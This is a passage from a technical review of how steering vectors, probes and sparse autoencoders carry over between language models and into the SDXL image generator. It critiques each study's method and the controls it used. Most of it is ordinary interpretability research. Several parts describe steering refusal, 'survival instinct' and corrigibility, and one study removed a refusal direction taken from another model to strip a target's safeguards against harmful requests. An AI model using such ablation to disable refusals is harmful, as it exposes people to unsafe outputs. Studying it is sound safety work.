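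The squared difference would catch this case, because it would be 1 instead of 0. But a reported difference of 0.03 is small only if the native vector moved the propensities by much more. Bello and colleagues do not compare the steered scores with unsteered scores or with the effect of a random vector. Their significance test checks only whether the correlations differ from zero, so two useless vectors would also pass it.

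They also report that mapped vectors changed how often the model refused harmful requests about as much as native vectors did.

### The constant that should cancel

Bello and colleagues map a steering vector v to A v + p. But the constant should cancel out of a steering vector, which is a difference of activations:

(A h₁ + p) − (A h₂ + p) = A (h₁ − h₂)

The correct mapped vector is therefore A v. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) makes the same point and leaves out the constant. Poppi and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting each model's average activation before fitting the map.

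In the toy example with kittens and puppies, suppose model B is shifted as well as rotated, with every word moved by (5, 0). The map must then add (5, 0) to every activation. "Kitten" is now at (2, 1) and "cat" at (2, 3), so the vector for "grown-up" is still (0, 2). The extra term in the published formula makes it (5, 2) instead, which moves "kitten" to (7, 3), far from every word.

The error adds the same p to every mapped vector. If p is long, vectors for quite different behaviours will point in nearly the same direction. Reversing a vector also no longer reverses its effect, because −v maps to −A v + p rather than −A v − p.

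How much this mistake mattered depends on the length of p, which Bello and colleagues do not report. The text about dogs suggests that p did not overwhelm the vector, or that the code left p out. Adding p probably made the mapped vectors worse, so the mistake is not a reason to dismiss the positive results. Mapping a random source vector with the same formula would have shown how much of the effect came from p alone.

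### A reconstruction error of 114

As direct evidence for the universal feature space, Bello and colleagues compare two sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, one for each model. Each autoencoder has 16,384 feature directions, which form the rows of a matrix. Each row has 2,304 entries for the 2B model and 3,584 for the 9B model. If both models contain the same features, some matrix M should turn the large model's feature matrix into the small model's. The best M left an error of about 114 (the square root of the sum of all squared errors). They consider this error low and call it strong evidence that the two feature spaces are almost linearly related.

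Whether an error of 114 is low depends on the size of the matrix. Lieberum and colleagues kept every feature direction at length 1 during training, and their final rescaling of the autoencoders leaves these directions unchanged. The squared entries in each of the 16,384 rows therefore add up to 1, which gives the matrix a total size of √16,384 = 128, so an error of 114 is not low.

It is also what an unrelated matrix would leave. The fit reproduces each column of the small model's matrix, a list of 16,384 numbers, from the 3,584 columns of the large model's matrix. With that many columns to combine, it can reproduce a share of 3,584/16,384, or about 22%, of the squared size of a random column. The expected error is therefore

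128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

The observed error is no lower than this, so the figure is no evidence of a linear relation.

Bello and colleagues report that random matrices of the same dimensions left much larger errors, probably because the random matrices had larger entries. If they filled the matrices with standard normal numbers, each row of the smaller one would have a length of about 48 instead of 1, and the expected error would be about 5,400. Dividing the error by the number of entries, as they also suggest, doesn't show a close fit either, because the typical error per entry (about 0.019) is nearly as large as the typical entry (about 0.021).

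The figure isn't evidence against a shared feature space either, because the fit assumes that the same row in both matrices describes the same feature. The two autoencoders were trained separately and their features are in arbitrary order, so row 57 might be about dogs in one and commas in the other. A fair test would first pair features that are active on the same text, then fit M on some of the pairs and measure the error on the rest. The steering results don't depend on this comparison.

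### Other transfers within a family

Lee, Weber and colleagues moved steering vectors between models of different sizes in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), shortly before Bello and colleagues' work and without running any anchor texts. They used the stored token vectors with which each model computes the probability of the next token. They fitted a matrix, with no constant term, to map one model's vectors for 100,000 tokens to another's. They then applied this matrix to steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and used the results from Llama 3 1B and 3B to steer Llama 3 8B.

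In theory this matrix is the wrong one, because by Roeder and colleagues' argument, activations and stored token vectors need different matrices unless the map is a rotation. The method still worked to some degree, which suggests that either the Llama 3 models are related by something close to a rotation or steering works even with an imprecise map.

Lee and colleagues also compared models within a family by their tables of cosines between token vectors. The tables agreed closely for most GPT-2 and Llama 3 models but poorly for Gemma 2, the family in which Bello and colleagues succeeded. The two results can both be right because the teams compared different things. Lee's team sampled tokens at random, so rare tokens counted as much as common ones, and the vectors of very rare tokens can be almost random. Bello's team used the Pile, which consists mostly of common tokens, and matched activations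 deep inside the models, where the context also matters.

A more recent paper, *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), has the best-controlled test. It used Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer and often stop to recheck it. Vitenko used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. At points where the smallest Qwen3 model was about to express doubt about its reasoning, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted the next step of the solution instead. The steering vector was the average change these edits made to the rebuilt activations.

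To carry this vector from the 1.7B model to larger ones, Vitenko fitted ridge regressions on about 46,700 token positions per target, taken from web pages and from the models' own reasoning. The mapped vector was then added at paragraph breaks, at a strength tuned for each target. The table gives the reduction in the length of the output on 400 mathematics questions, where a negative number means longer output:

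| Vector added | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited-description vector from the 1.7B model, mapped | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Random vector from the 1.7B model, mapped | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5% |
| Ordinary difference of averages, native | 26.7% | 25.9% | not tested |
| Ordinary difference of averages from the 1.7B model, mapped | 22.0% | 30.6% | not tested |

(Two figures, −3.5% for the 235B model and 30.6% for the 30B model, come from the separate questions that Vitenko used to tune the strength. On those questions, the edited-description vector shortened the 30B model's output by 42.4%.)

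The random vectors show that passing a vector through the map is not enough to shorten the output. For the 8B model, the last two rows compare a mapped vector with a native one made by the same recipe, and the mapped vector kept about 82% of the effect. The vector in the top row had a larger effect than the native vector in the third row, but their recipes differ, so this does not show that mapping improves a vector.

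The side effects also carried over. On hard competition problems, the vector lowered accuracy by 7.0 percentage points in the 1.7B model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the larger models.

Vitenko used layers at the same relative depth in both models, about 70% of the way through. In a small trial on the 8B model, steering worked about equally well at layers between 61% and 83% of the way through, but was too weak at a layer halfway through. If Gemma 2 behaves similarly, Bello and colleagues made their test harder by choosing a target layer 48% of the way through, though the best depth may differ between behaviours.

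### Affine and nonlinear maps

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also transferred steering vectors between language models, in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team had mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, which they fitted on the same data from which they derived the vectors. Poppi and colleagues say the transferred interventions included refusal and the removal of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

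The choice of data is an obvious difference, but it should have made an affine map's task easier. If there are fewer anchors than numbers in a source activation, an affine map without a penalty can usually fit every anchor exactly. It then maps the average activation for each set of prompts exactly too, so

A v_S = v_T

and the mapped vector is identical to the native one. Success would mean little in that case, because anyone who runs those prompts through the target model could compute the native vector directly. With more anchors or a penalty, the match is only approximate, but the map still sees the very contrast it has to carry. A failure is therefore puzzling if the map had to carry only an average difference. It would be less surprising if the map had to reproduce whole activations token by token, because errors in any direction could then disturb the output.

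The length of the mapped vector may also affect the results. The penalty in ridge regression shrinks the vector, especially along directions in which the anchors vary little. Poppi and colleagues found that mapped vectors steered less, and less consistently, when they were not rescaled to suit the target model. Vitenko rescaled every mapped vector and tuned its strength. An affine map can look much worse than it is if researchers compare unscaled vectors at one fixed strength.

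Another possibility is that the relation between the models is nonlinear, as in the example with three features in two dimensions. Direct comparisons suggest that nonlinear maps bring only a modest gain. On web and chat text, Vitenko's ridge map predicted 43.7% of the variance in the 8B model's activations and 50.0% in the 30B model's. Adding a small neural network raised this to 46.5% and 51.2%. Poppi and colleagues found no clear advantage for a small network over linear maps when they steered image generators through their text encoders. Neither study tested the autoencoder that Oozeer and colleagues used, and a larger nonlinear map might bring a larger gain. But Vitenko's vector steered well even though the ridge map missed half or more of the variance, so predicting activations better may do little to improve steering.

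With a nonlinear map, the same steering vector can also produce different changes in the large model, depending on the activation it is added to. In the three-feature example, adding the dog vector (1, 0) to an activation of zero changes the large model's activation by (1, 0, 0), which is pure "dog". Adding it to a French activation of strength 2 takes the small model from (−1, 1.73) to (0, 1.73), which the nonlinear map turns into a change of (0, −0.5, 0), so the dog vector only makes the text less French. An affine map gives the same mapped vector in both cases, so a researcher can add one fixed vector throughout a text.

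## Transfer between language models of different families

Bello and colleagues limited their hypothesis to models that share a tokenizer and have similar training data. Llama, Qwen and Gemma come from different companies and have different tokenizers and training data. A word may be one token in one model and three in another, so researchers can't match activations token by token. Instead, they usually take one activation per text from each model, often at the last token.

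### Different rules for probes and steering vectors

A map can transfer probes as well as steering vectors. A probe is a direction w that detects a concept. The larger the inner product w · h, the more strongly the activation h shows the concept. By Roeder and colleagues' argument, probes and steering vectors need different matrices. Sadeghi and Becker give the rules for models of different widths, where the matrix has no inverse.

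Suppose an affine map turns model A's activations into model B's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Adding a steering vector v in model A moves the mapped activation by M v, so M v is the vector to add in model B. For a probe the situation is reversed. The activation now comes from model B, while the probe w works on activations from model A. This calls for a second map, fitted in the other direction:

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

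w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't change which texts score highest. The probe for model B is therefore Nᵀw, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map.

The four animals from the toy example show the difference. Suppose a word at (x, y) in model A is at (x + y, y) in model C. The forward map M then has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the reverse map N has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Age is the first number in model A, so model A's age probe is (1, 0). The probe rule changes it to (1, −1), while the steering rule leaves it at (1, 0).

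| Word | Model A | Model C | Age score, probe rule | Age score, steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | (1, 3) | (4, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| cat | (3, 3) | (6, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| puppy | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| dog | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | 3 | 4 |

With the probe rule, each word gets the same score as it did in model A. With the steering rule, "kitten" and "dog" both score 4, so the probe can't distinguish the adult from the young animal.

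For the steering vector "grown-up", which is (2, 0) in model A, the steering rule is the correct one. It gives (2, 0), which moves "kitten" from (4, 3) to (6, 3), the position of "cat". The probe rule gives (2, −2), which moves "kitten" to (6, 1), a position that in model C would represent a dog even older than "dog". If the map is a rotation, both rules give the same vector.

### Carrying whole autoencoders by stitching

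Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used both rules to transfer sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between models of one family. They trained a map from the small model to the large one together with a map back. Training minimised each map's error plus the error after a round trip, so that each map would roughly undo the other.

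They paired a layer of the small model with the layer of the large model whose activations correlated best with it. For Gemma 2, this matched layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B model, both a little over three quarters of the way through. Bello and colleagues instead list layer 20 for both models.

To test the maps, they ran text through the early layers of one model, then passed the mapped activations to the late layers of the other. Going from the 2B model to the 9B model gave a next-token loss of 3.28, which is worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36, where lower is better). The other direction gave 2.73. The map from the 2B model to the 9B model therefore loses much of the information the larger model uses to predict text, though it may still carry individual directions well.

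An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one that detects the feature in an activation and one that writes it back. The detecting direction is a probe, so the transpose of the downward map (from the large model to the small one) transfers it to the large model. The upward map transfers the writing direction. This is equivalent to mapping the large model's activation down, running the small model's autoencoder on it, and mapping the output up. The transferred autoencoders did better than random ones but clearly worse than those trained on the large model. The method is limited because all the transferred directions lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's activations.

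An autoencoder carried over from another model is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen's team trained autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a very small model, starting either from random numbers or from an autoencoder carried over from Pythia 70M. Those that started from the carried-over autoencoder needed 30 to 50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance in the activations, including the computation for fitting the maps. These figures assume the activations are already stored, so they leave out the computation needed to collect them from the two models. For small autoencoders, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

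On average across eight classification tasks, probes trained on the 70M Pythia model and applied to the 160M Pythia model through the map were about as accurate as probes trained on the 160M model itself.

Steering results were less consistent. The task was to make Gemma 2 answer in another European language, using vectors computed from 100 pairs of parallel sentences in English and that language. The mapped vector worked about as well as the native one for some languages but hardly at all for others, a difference hidden by an average over all languages. With the Bulgarian vector mapped from the 9B model to the 2B model, 1% of answers were in Bulgarian, compared with 31% with the native vector.

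### Concept vectors across families

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of transfer across families. It used an ordinary least-squares map to transfer vectors for eleven concepts between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table below shows four of the results with Llama 2 as the target. The first three rows give the average probability of the answer that shows the concept, and the last row gives the share of harmful outputs.

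| Concept | No vector | Native | From Qwen2 | From Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 33.86% | 60.00% | 59.95% | 59.97% |
| Corrigibility | 63.80% | 91.20% | 91.36% | 91.41% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 74.64% | 73.27% | 73.04% | 73.62% |
| Harmfulness | 0% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The match is suspiciously close, probably because of the choice of anchors. Huang's team fitted each map on the same contrasting texts they used to compute the vector. With few enough texts, such a map exactly reproduces any native vector that is a difference of averages. Consistent with this, the match was looser for concepts whose vectors were principal components rather than differences of averages. On a ten-point scale for fear, Qwen2 scored 6.26 with its native vector and 9.20 with the one from Llama 3.1. In the third row of the table, the native vector itself had no effect, so there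 was no effect to transfer.

In a more demanding experiment, Huang and colleagues used a map fitted on texts for one concept to transfer the vector for another. They report that these maps also worked, and that vectors from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters could steer Qwen2 7B.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) fitted their maps on general text from the start. Their source was a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B whose features already had labels such as "chess-related terminology". The targets were GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1 models. The anchors were 500,000 sentences from the Pile. Because the models tokenize text differently, the researchers represented each sentence by the highest value of each entry across its tokens.

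In one test, they computed two steering vectors for each of ten concepts, such as gardening and video games. They computed the native vector directly in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the other from the same texts in the autoencoder's feature space, then mapped it into Llama. A language model judged whether the steered text was about the concept. The faithfulness score is the increase in the share of texts judged to be about the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase, at the best of several steering strengths. For example, going from 10% to 55% scores 50, because the share rose by 45 of a possible 90 points.

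| Llama layer | Native | Rotation | Least squares | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

On average the rotation came within 5.6 points of native steering, which is about 85% of the native effect. The gap was 14.4 points at layer 19, where native steering worked best. (Because the autoencoder has 16,384 features and Llama's activations are much narrower, the "rotation" also discards many dimensions.)

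Least squares could have produced a rotation, since every rotation is a linear map, so its failure is probably due to noise. The regression had no penalty, and most autoencoder features are rarely active, so their coefficients depend on a few sentences each. In a related test, where the map had to pick out the Llama neuron for a given concept, least squares scored 0.85 out of 1 with 10,000 sentences but only 0.03 with 500,000. Rare features that never appeared in the smaller sample could not add noise to that fit. The failure is therefore not evidence that the true relation between the models is a rotation.

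### How much probes and steering vectors keep

Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering vectors between the same models, so their results allow the two to be compared. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and fitted ridge regressions on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews, in both directions between each pair of models, which gives twelve transfers. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that a vector could not do better just by being stronger.

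They measured a probe by the probability that it scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, where chance is 0.5. The table gives the share of the target's own result that the carried direction kept, counting only the part above chance for probes:

| What they carried | Correct rule | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probes into Llama or Qwen | 81–91% | 62–87% |
| Probes into Gemma | 86–91% | −10–17% |
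| Steering vectors from Llama or Qwen | 44–93% | 21–85% |
| Steering vectors from Gemma | 62–81% | −13–7% |

The wrong rule can completely destroy a direction, and the choice of rule matters most for Gemma. In Gemma, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers steers well but barely works as a probe (0.60).

In eleven of the twelve transfers, the probe kept more of its performance than the steering vector. This may overstate the difference, because the target model's own probes score 0.96 to 0.98, and near that ceiling a probe can lose much of its separating power while its score drops only a little. On a scale without a ceiling, the probe kept more in nine of the twelve. The maps predicted only 13 to 47% of the variance on the concept texts, compared with 48 to 70% on neutral text, so better maps might improve the steering.

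Vectors for positive sentiment mapped into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, but still produced 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's own vector apparently contains a large component unrelated to sentiment, which the mapped vectors lack. A low cosine similarity with the native vector therefore doesn't prove that a transfer failed.

### Weak and failed transfers

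*Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (Agarwal, August 2026) reports less encouraging results. Across 20 ordered pairs of models, transferred vectors won 71.0% of comparisons, native vectors 68.0% and the baseline 65.7%, a gap that was not significant (p = 0.14). This is not evidence for transfer, and it is at most weak evidence against it, because the native vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points and so left very little effect for a transferred vector to reproduce.

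Agarwal's win rates also come from one chosen steering strength, which can mislead. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested this by steering single models both in chat and as agents that use tools. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect in the agent setting ranged from 7% to 111% of the effect in chat, depending on the steering strength. In all five cases Pinto could score, the vector's effect looked larger in the agent setting than in chat at one steering strength and smaller at another.

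The same could happen when researchers compare a mapped vector with a native one. Suppose both vectors have the same full effect, but the native vector reaches half of it at strength 4 and the mapped vector at strength 6. The mapped vector would look poor at strength 5 but equal to the native one at strength 12. Measuring the effect across a range of strengths would show that the mapped vector only needs a larger multiplier.

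*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tests the transfer of an entire activation instead of one direction. A small neural network learned to convert one model's activation for a question into another model's. For the three pairs among Qwen2 0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B, the converted activation was closest to the second model's activation for the same question, out of 20 questions, in 45 to 50% of cases, against 5% by chance. For transfer from Qwen2 into the encoder of FLAN-T5, a relative of the T5 encoder in Flux.1, the rate was 5%, the same as chance.

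Cárdenas Piepereit then gave the target model a prompt consisting only of "Answer:" and replaced the activation at its last token with the mapped one. A trial succeeded if the text that followed was closer to the original question than to the 19 others. From Qwen2 to Phi-3-mini, this happened in 23.3% of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from a wrong question. Both transfers into Mistral had a success rate of zero. Even the successful outputs were only loosely related to the original questions. For example, the activation for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have.

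Mistral's result shows that a map can predict activations fairly well and still have no visible effect on the output. The map may not be at fault, because the experiment had no condition in which Mistral received its own activation for the question. Without that condition, it is possible that replacing a single activation doesn't work in Mistral at all. Replacing a whole activation is also a harder test of a map than adding one vector.

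### Whether the anchors cover the concept

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of transfer across families. It covers all 110 ordered pairs of eleven chat models, which come from five families and have 1 to 72 billion parameters. The earlier failures it cites include a study by Syed (2026), in which a mapped direction for misaligned behaviour changed the output no more than random directions did. Armstrong and colleagues argue that such failures depend on which texts the researchers used to fit the map.

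Their main example is refusal. They computed a refusal vector in each source model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, mapped it to the target model with ridge regression, and added the mapped vector to the target's activations while the target answered harmless requests. Recovery is the resulting increase in refusals divided by the increase produced by the target's own refusal vector.

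| Vector and anchor texts | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Mapped, 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Mapped, ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless instructions | 102% |
| Mapped, the same but with instructions from other collections | 88% |
| Mapped, school mathematics problems only | 2% |
| Random source vector, mapped with ordinary questions | 0% |
| Random vector in the target | 1% |

Using sixteen harmful and sixteen harmless instructions as anchors was enough to recover 102% of the native effect. With anchors of this kind, recovery was the same between families as within them. A vector from Llama 3.2 1B steered Llama 3.1 70B with 101% of the native effect. Recovery was 97% and 102% for the two smallest target models, although Agarwal had reported that transfer gets worse below about 1.7 billion parameters.

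This happens because ridge regression shrinks a vector more along directions in which the anchors vary less. If the anchors vary along two uncorrelated directions, the map keeps a fraction S/(S + λ) of the vector's component along each one, where S is the sum of the anchors' squared deviations in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, S = 90 for the first direction and S = 2.5 for the second, the map keeps 90% of the first component and 20% of the second. A vector with equal components, (1, 1), becomes (0.9, 0.2), which points 32 degrees away from the original, and rescaling it doesn't correct the angle.

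Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score as the length after this shrinkage divided by the original length. In the example it is 0.92/1.41, or 0.65. They prove that the angle between the mapped and native vectors is small if coverage is close to 1 and the two models are linearly related on the texts concerned. Researchers can compute the score before steering anything, since it requires only the source model and the anchors. Refusal vectors with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

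Coverage could also explain why Chen and colleagues' maps worked for some languages and not others, if their anchors contained little text in the languages that failed. It explains the failures with Mistral less well, because there the map often did find the right activation.

The 102% is weaker evidence for a shared organisation than it looks, because the anchors included harmful and harmless instructions. The map was therefore fitted on the contrast it had to transfer, as in Huang and colleagues' main experiment. Armstrong's team also recovered 97% with a native vector computed from sixteen instructions of each kind, so for refusal the transfer saves no work.

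The 54% is the better measure of what two models share without such help. It is close to the lower results of Sadeghi and Becker, who also used neutral anchors, and well below the 85% in *Atlas-Alignment*, which tested everyday topics that general text covers well. Except for Syed's result, these studies are largely consistent with each other. A general map carries a substantial part of a steering vector between families, and how much depends on the concept. Poor coverage may explain Syed's result, but nobody has shown that it does.

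The case for saving work is stronger for probes. Armstrong's team also transferred a sentiment probe, using a map whose anchors included ten unlabelled reviews. The transferred probe was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target model from ten labelled reviews. They transferred it with the steering rule, which works when the difference between the target's own averages is a good probe, as it was for most of these models. They did not use the sentiment direction for steering.

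Transfer can also remove safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues took a refusal direction transferred from another model and deleted it from the target model's activations. A safety classifier then flagged 33 to 54% of the target's answers to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 53% when they deleted the target's own refusal direction and 6 to 8% when they left the activations unchanged.

### Controls for a transfer claim

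Four comparisons separate a real transfer from the alternatives:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Native vector, made by the same recipe | The target can't be steered this way at all |
| Random vector of the same length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Shuffled map, fitted on mismatched texts | Any vector typical of the target's activations has the effect |
| Held-out concept, absent from the anchors | The anchors already contained the native vector |

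Comparison with the target model's native vector matters most when a transfer fails. Armstrong and colleagues left Mistral 7B out as a target for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with. Even with its own refusal vector, it refused only 20% of harmless requests, so ten failed transfers into Mistral would have been weak evidence that the maps were at fault.

Random vectors can change a model's behaviour. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know", a random vector raised the rate of that answer by up to 9 percentage points on questions where the model was unsure, compared with 18 to 44 points for the native vector.

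A plain random vector is also a weak control, because it points mostly in directions that rarely occur in the target's activations. A mapped vector is a weighted average of the target's activations, so it always lies among the directions that do occur. A fairer control is to shuffle the anchors so that each text's source activation is paired with a different text's target activation, refit the map, and rescale the resulting vector to the same length. The random source vectors that Armstrong and colleagues passed through the real map serve much the same purpose.

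Removing the exact prompts from the anchors is not enough to hold out a concept. Instructions from other collections still raised recovery from 54% to 88% because they contained the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers should therefore exclude the whole contrast from the anchors or report results both with and without it.

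## Changing what an image generator draws with vectors from a language model

The studies of transfer between model families all transferred vectors into models that produce text. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, transferred vectors from language models into SDXL, an image generator from 2023. When they gave SDXL the prompt "a photo of a wardrobe" and added a vector from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, it drew a fish. They added the vector to the output of SDXL's text encoders, which changed the encoded prompt and left the denoiser unmodified.

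### The Jacobian lens

Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors with the Jacobian lens rather than from pairs of contrasting prompts. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method in July 2026. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens gives the direction in which a small change to a chosen layer's activation most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

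At the end of a language model, each word t has a stored vector uₜ. The word's score is the inner product of uₜ with the final activation, apart from a rescaling that is the same for all words. The lens works backwards from this score with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry (i, j) is the change in the ith number of the final activation for each unit of change in the jth number of the earlier one. If h(p) is the activation at the chosen layer and position p, and h_L(p′) is the final activation at position p′, then the averaged Jacobian is

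J = average over texts and positions p of Σ ∂h_L(p′)/∂h(p)

where the sum runs over position p and all later positions p′. The lens vector for word t is

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

Suppose activations have two numbers, J has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 2), and the stored vector for "elephant" is (1, 1). The lens vector is then (1, 2.5). Raising the first number of the activation by 0.1 raises the score of "elephant" by 0.1, and raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.25. A push of fixed length therefore raises the score most if it points along (1, 2.5).

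*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* uses the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to show why the later positions matter. The model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although that word is very unlikely to come next. Pushing the activation at "Jordan" towards basketball makes the word more likely a few tokens later, and the lens includes that later effect. The review also says derivatives are better here than a regression from middle activations to final ones, because a regression would pick up everything that usually accompanies basketball, while the Jacobian isolates the effect of a small change in the activation.

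Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian in any single context. If a push raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens does not detect it. They show that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, stay steady from one token to the next, and are the same in different contexts. The topic of a document behaves like this, so the lens probably works relatively well for names of objects.

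Murphy and Brostow answer that a steering vector is also the same in every context, and that among fixed vectors of a given length, the lens vector raises the word's score most on average. This is correct for small changes to the activations, but steering makes large ones. According to the review, errors in the lens are likely to do more harm in steering than in reading activations.

The lens also works only for words that are a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that "photoperiodism" may be several tokens. No single word names a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

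### Fitting a rotation on some words and testing it on others

Murphy and Brostow fitted a map between two models using words as anchors instead of texts. They computed lens vectors separately in each model, averaging over 256 Wikipedia passages, and paired the vectors for the same word. The models don't have to share a tokenizer, as long as each word is a single token in both. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 met this condition in all five model families and passed further filters.

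They subtracted each model's average lens vector over the 6,000 fitting words from its lens vectors. Using those words, they then fitted a Procrustes rotation, which also drops dimensions that have no partner in the other model. They tested it on 300 other words that shared no stem with the fitting words, so fitting on "elephants" could not help with "elephant".

The comparison covered 56 ordered pairs among 17 models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. For each test word, they mapped the source model's lens vector, added it to the target's activations, and compared the result with the effect of adding the target's own lens vector for the word (the native vector). Pushing a model towards "dog" also raises "puppy" more than "carburettor", so they also recorded side effects, their term for the changes in about 2,500 other words.

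| Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Native vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test word ranked first, vector added 53% of the way through | 95.5% | 91.7% | 98.2% |
| Rise in the word's log-probability, 87% of the way through | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| Correlation of side effects with the native vector's, 53% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Correlation of side effects with the native vector's, 87% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |

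Murphy and Brostow's headline figure is that a rotation keeps 92% of what the best linear map, a ridge regression on the same words, achieves. This is the ratio of the correlations in the last two rows. On the first two rows, the rotation does at least as well as the regression, but those tests are easy to pass because the added vector was about as long as a typical activation after subtracting the average. The side effects are more informative, and a rotation fitted on mismatched words gave a correlation of zero.

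Lens vectors aren't essential for this. When Murphy and Brostow used ordinary activations, averaged over text snippets ending in the word, a rotation reached a correlation of 0.81 and ridge regression 0.89. They also used such a rotation, fitted on single words, to map vectors for seven character traits between chat models. The mapped vectors moved the traits in the right direction, with 57% of the native effect (uncertainty range 38% to 78%). Armstrong and colleagues' map fitted on ordinary questions gave a similar figure for refusal.

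### Swapping objects in SDXL

SDXL has two text encoders, each the text half of a CLIP model. For each token of the prompt, the generator joins the activations from the second-to-last layer of both encoders, which have 768 and 1,280 numbers. The denoiser also receives a single embedding of the whole prompt (*SDXL*, 2023). Unlike Qwen-Image, SDXL does not use a general language model as its encoder. Because CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, its activations already reflect what things look like.

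Murphy and Brostow divided the encoded prompt "a photo of a wardrobe" into five blocks:

| Block | Encoder | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller | Average over the tokens of "wardrobe" |
| 2 | Smaller | Average over the end marker and the padding after it |
| 3 | Larger | Average over the tokens of "wardrobe" |
| 4 | Larger | Average over the end marker and the padding after it |
| 5 | Larger | Embedding of the whole prompt |

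For each language model, they fitted five maps, one per block, on 6,980 words. Each map took a word's lens vector, from a layer 87% of the way through the language model, and predicted SDXL's ordinary encoding of "a photo of a" followed by that word. The maps therefore connect how a language model's output responds to changes in its activations with how CLIP encodes words.

To turn the wardrobe into a fish, they took the lens vector for "fish" minus the one for "wardrobe" and passed the difference through the five maps. They added each result δⱼ to its block eⱼ:

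eⱼ becomes eⱼ + 1.5 mⱼ δⱼ/‖δⱼ‖

Here mⱼ is the typical distance between the encodings of two objects in that block. If that distance is 10, the push has length 15. The five tokens before the word stayed unchanged. The factor of 1.5 came from a trial on 15 other pairs of objects. With smaller factors, the old object tended to remain in the picture, and with larger ones, the picture often showed neither object.

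The test used 60 pairs drawn from 40 object classes whose names were not used to fit the maps. For each pair, SDXL generated 16 pictures from different random noise. The four source models, all text-only, were Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 12B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 32B. To score a picture, Murphy and Brostow embedded it with DINOv2 and checked which of the 40 classes had the closest average embedding.

| Vector added to the encoded prompt | Pictures showing the new object |
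|---|---|
| SDXL's own (native) | 89% |
| Lens vector, best linear map | 66% |
| Lens vector, rotation with rescaled axes | 60% |
| Lens vector, rotation | 55% |
| Ordinary activations, rotation | 51% |
| GloVe word vectors, rotation | 43% |
| Controls | at most 0.2% |

The native vector is the difference between SDXL's own encodings of the two prompts. Adding it is close to changing the prompt, and typing "fish" is a more reliable way to get a fish. The experiment is useful for what it shows about the models. A plain rotation reached 62% of the native vector's success rate, while arbitrary vectors of the same size, used as controls, almost never produced the intended object.

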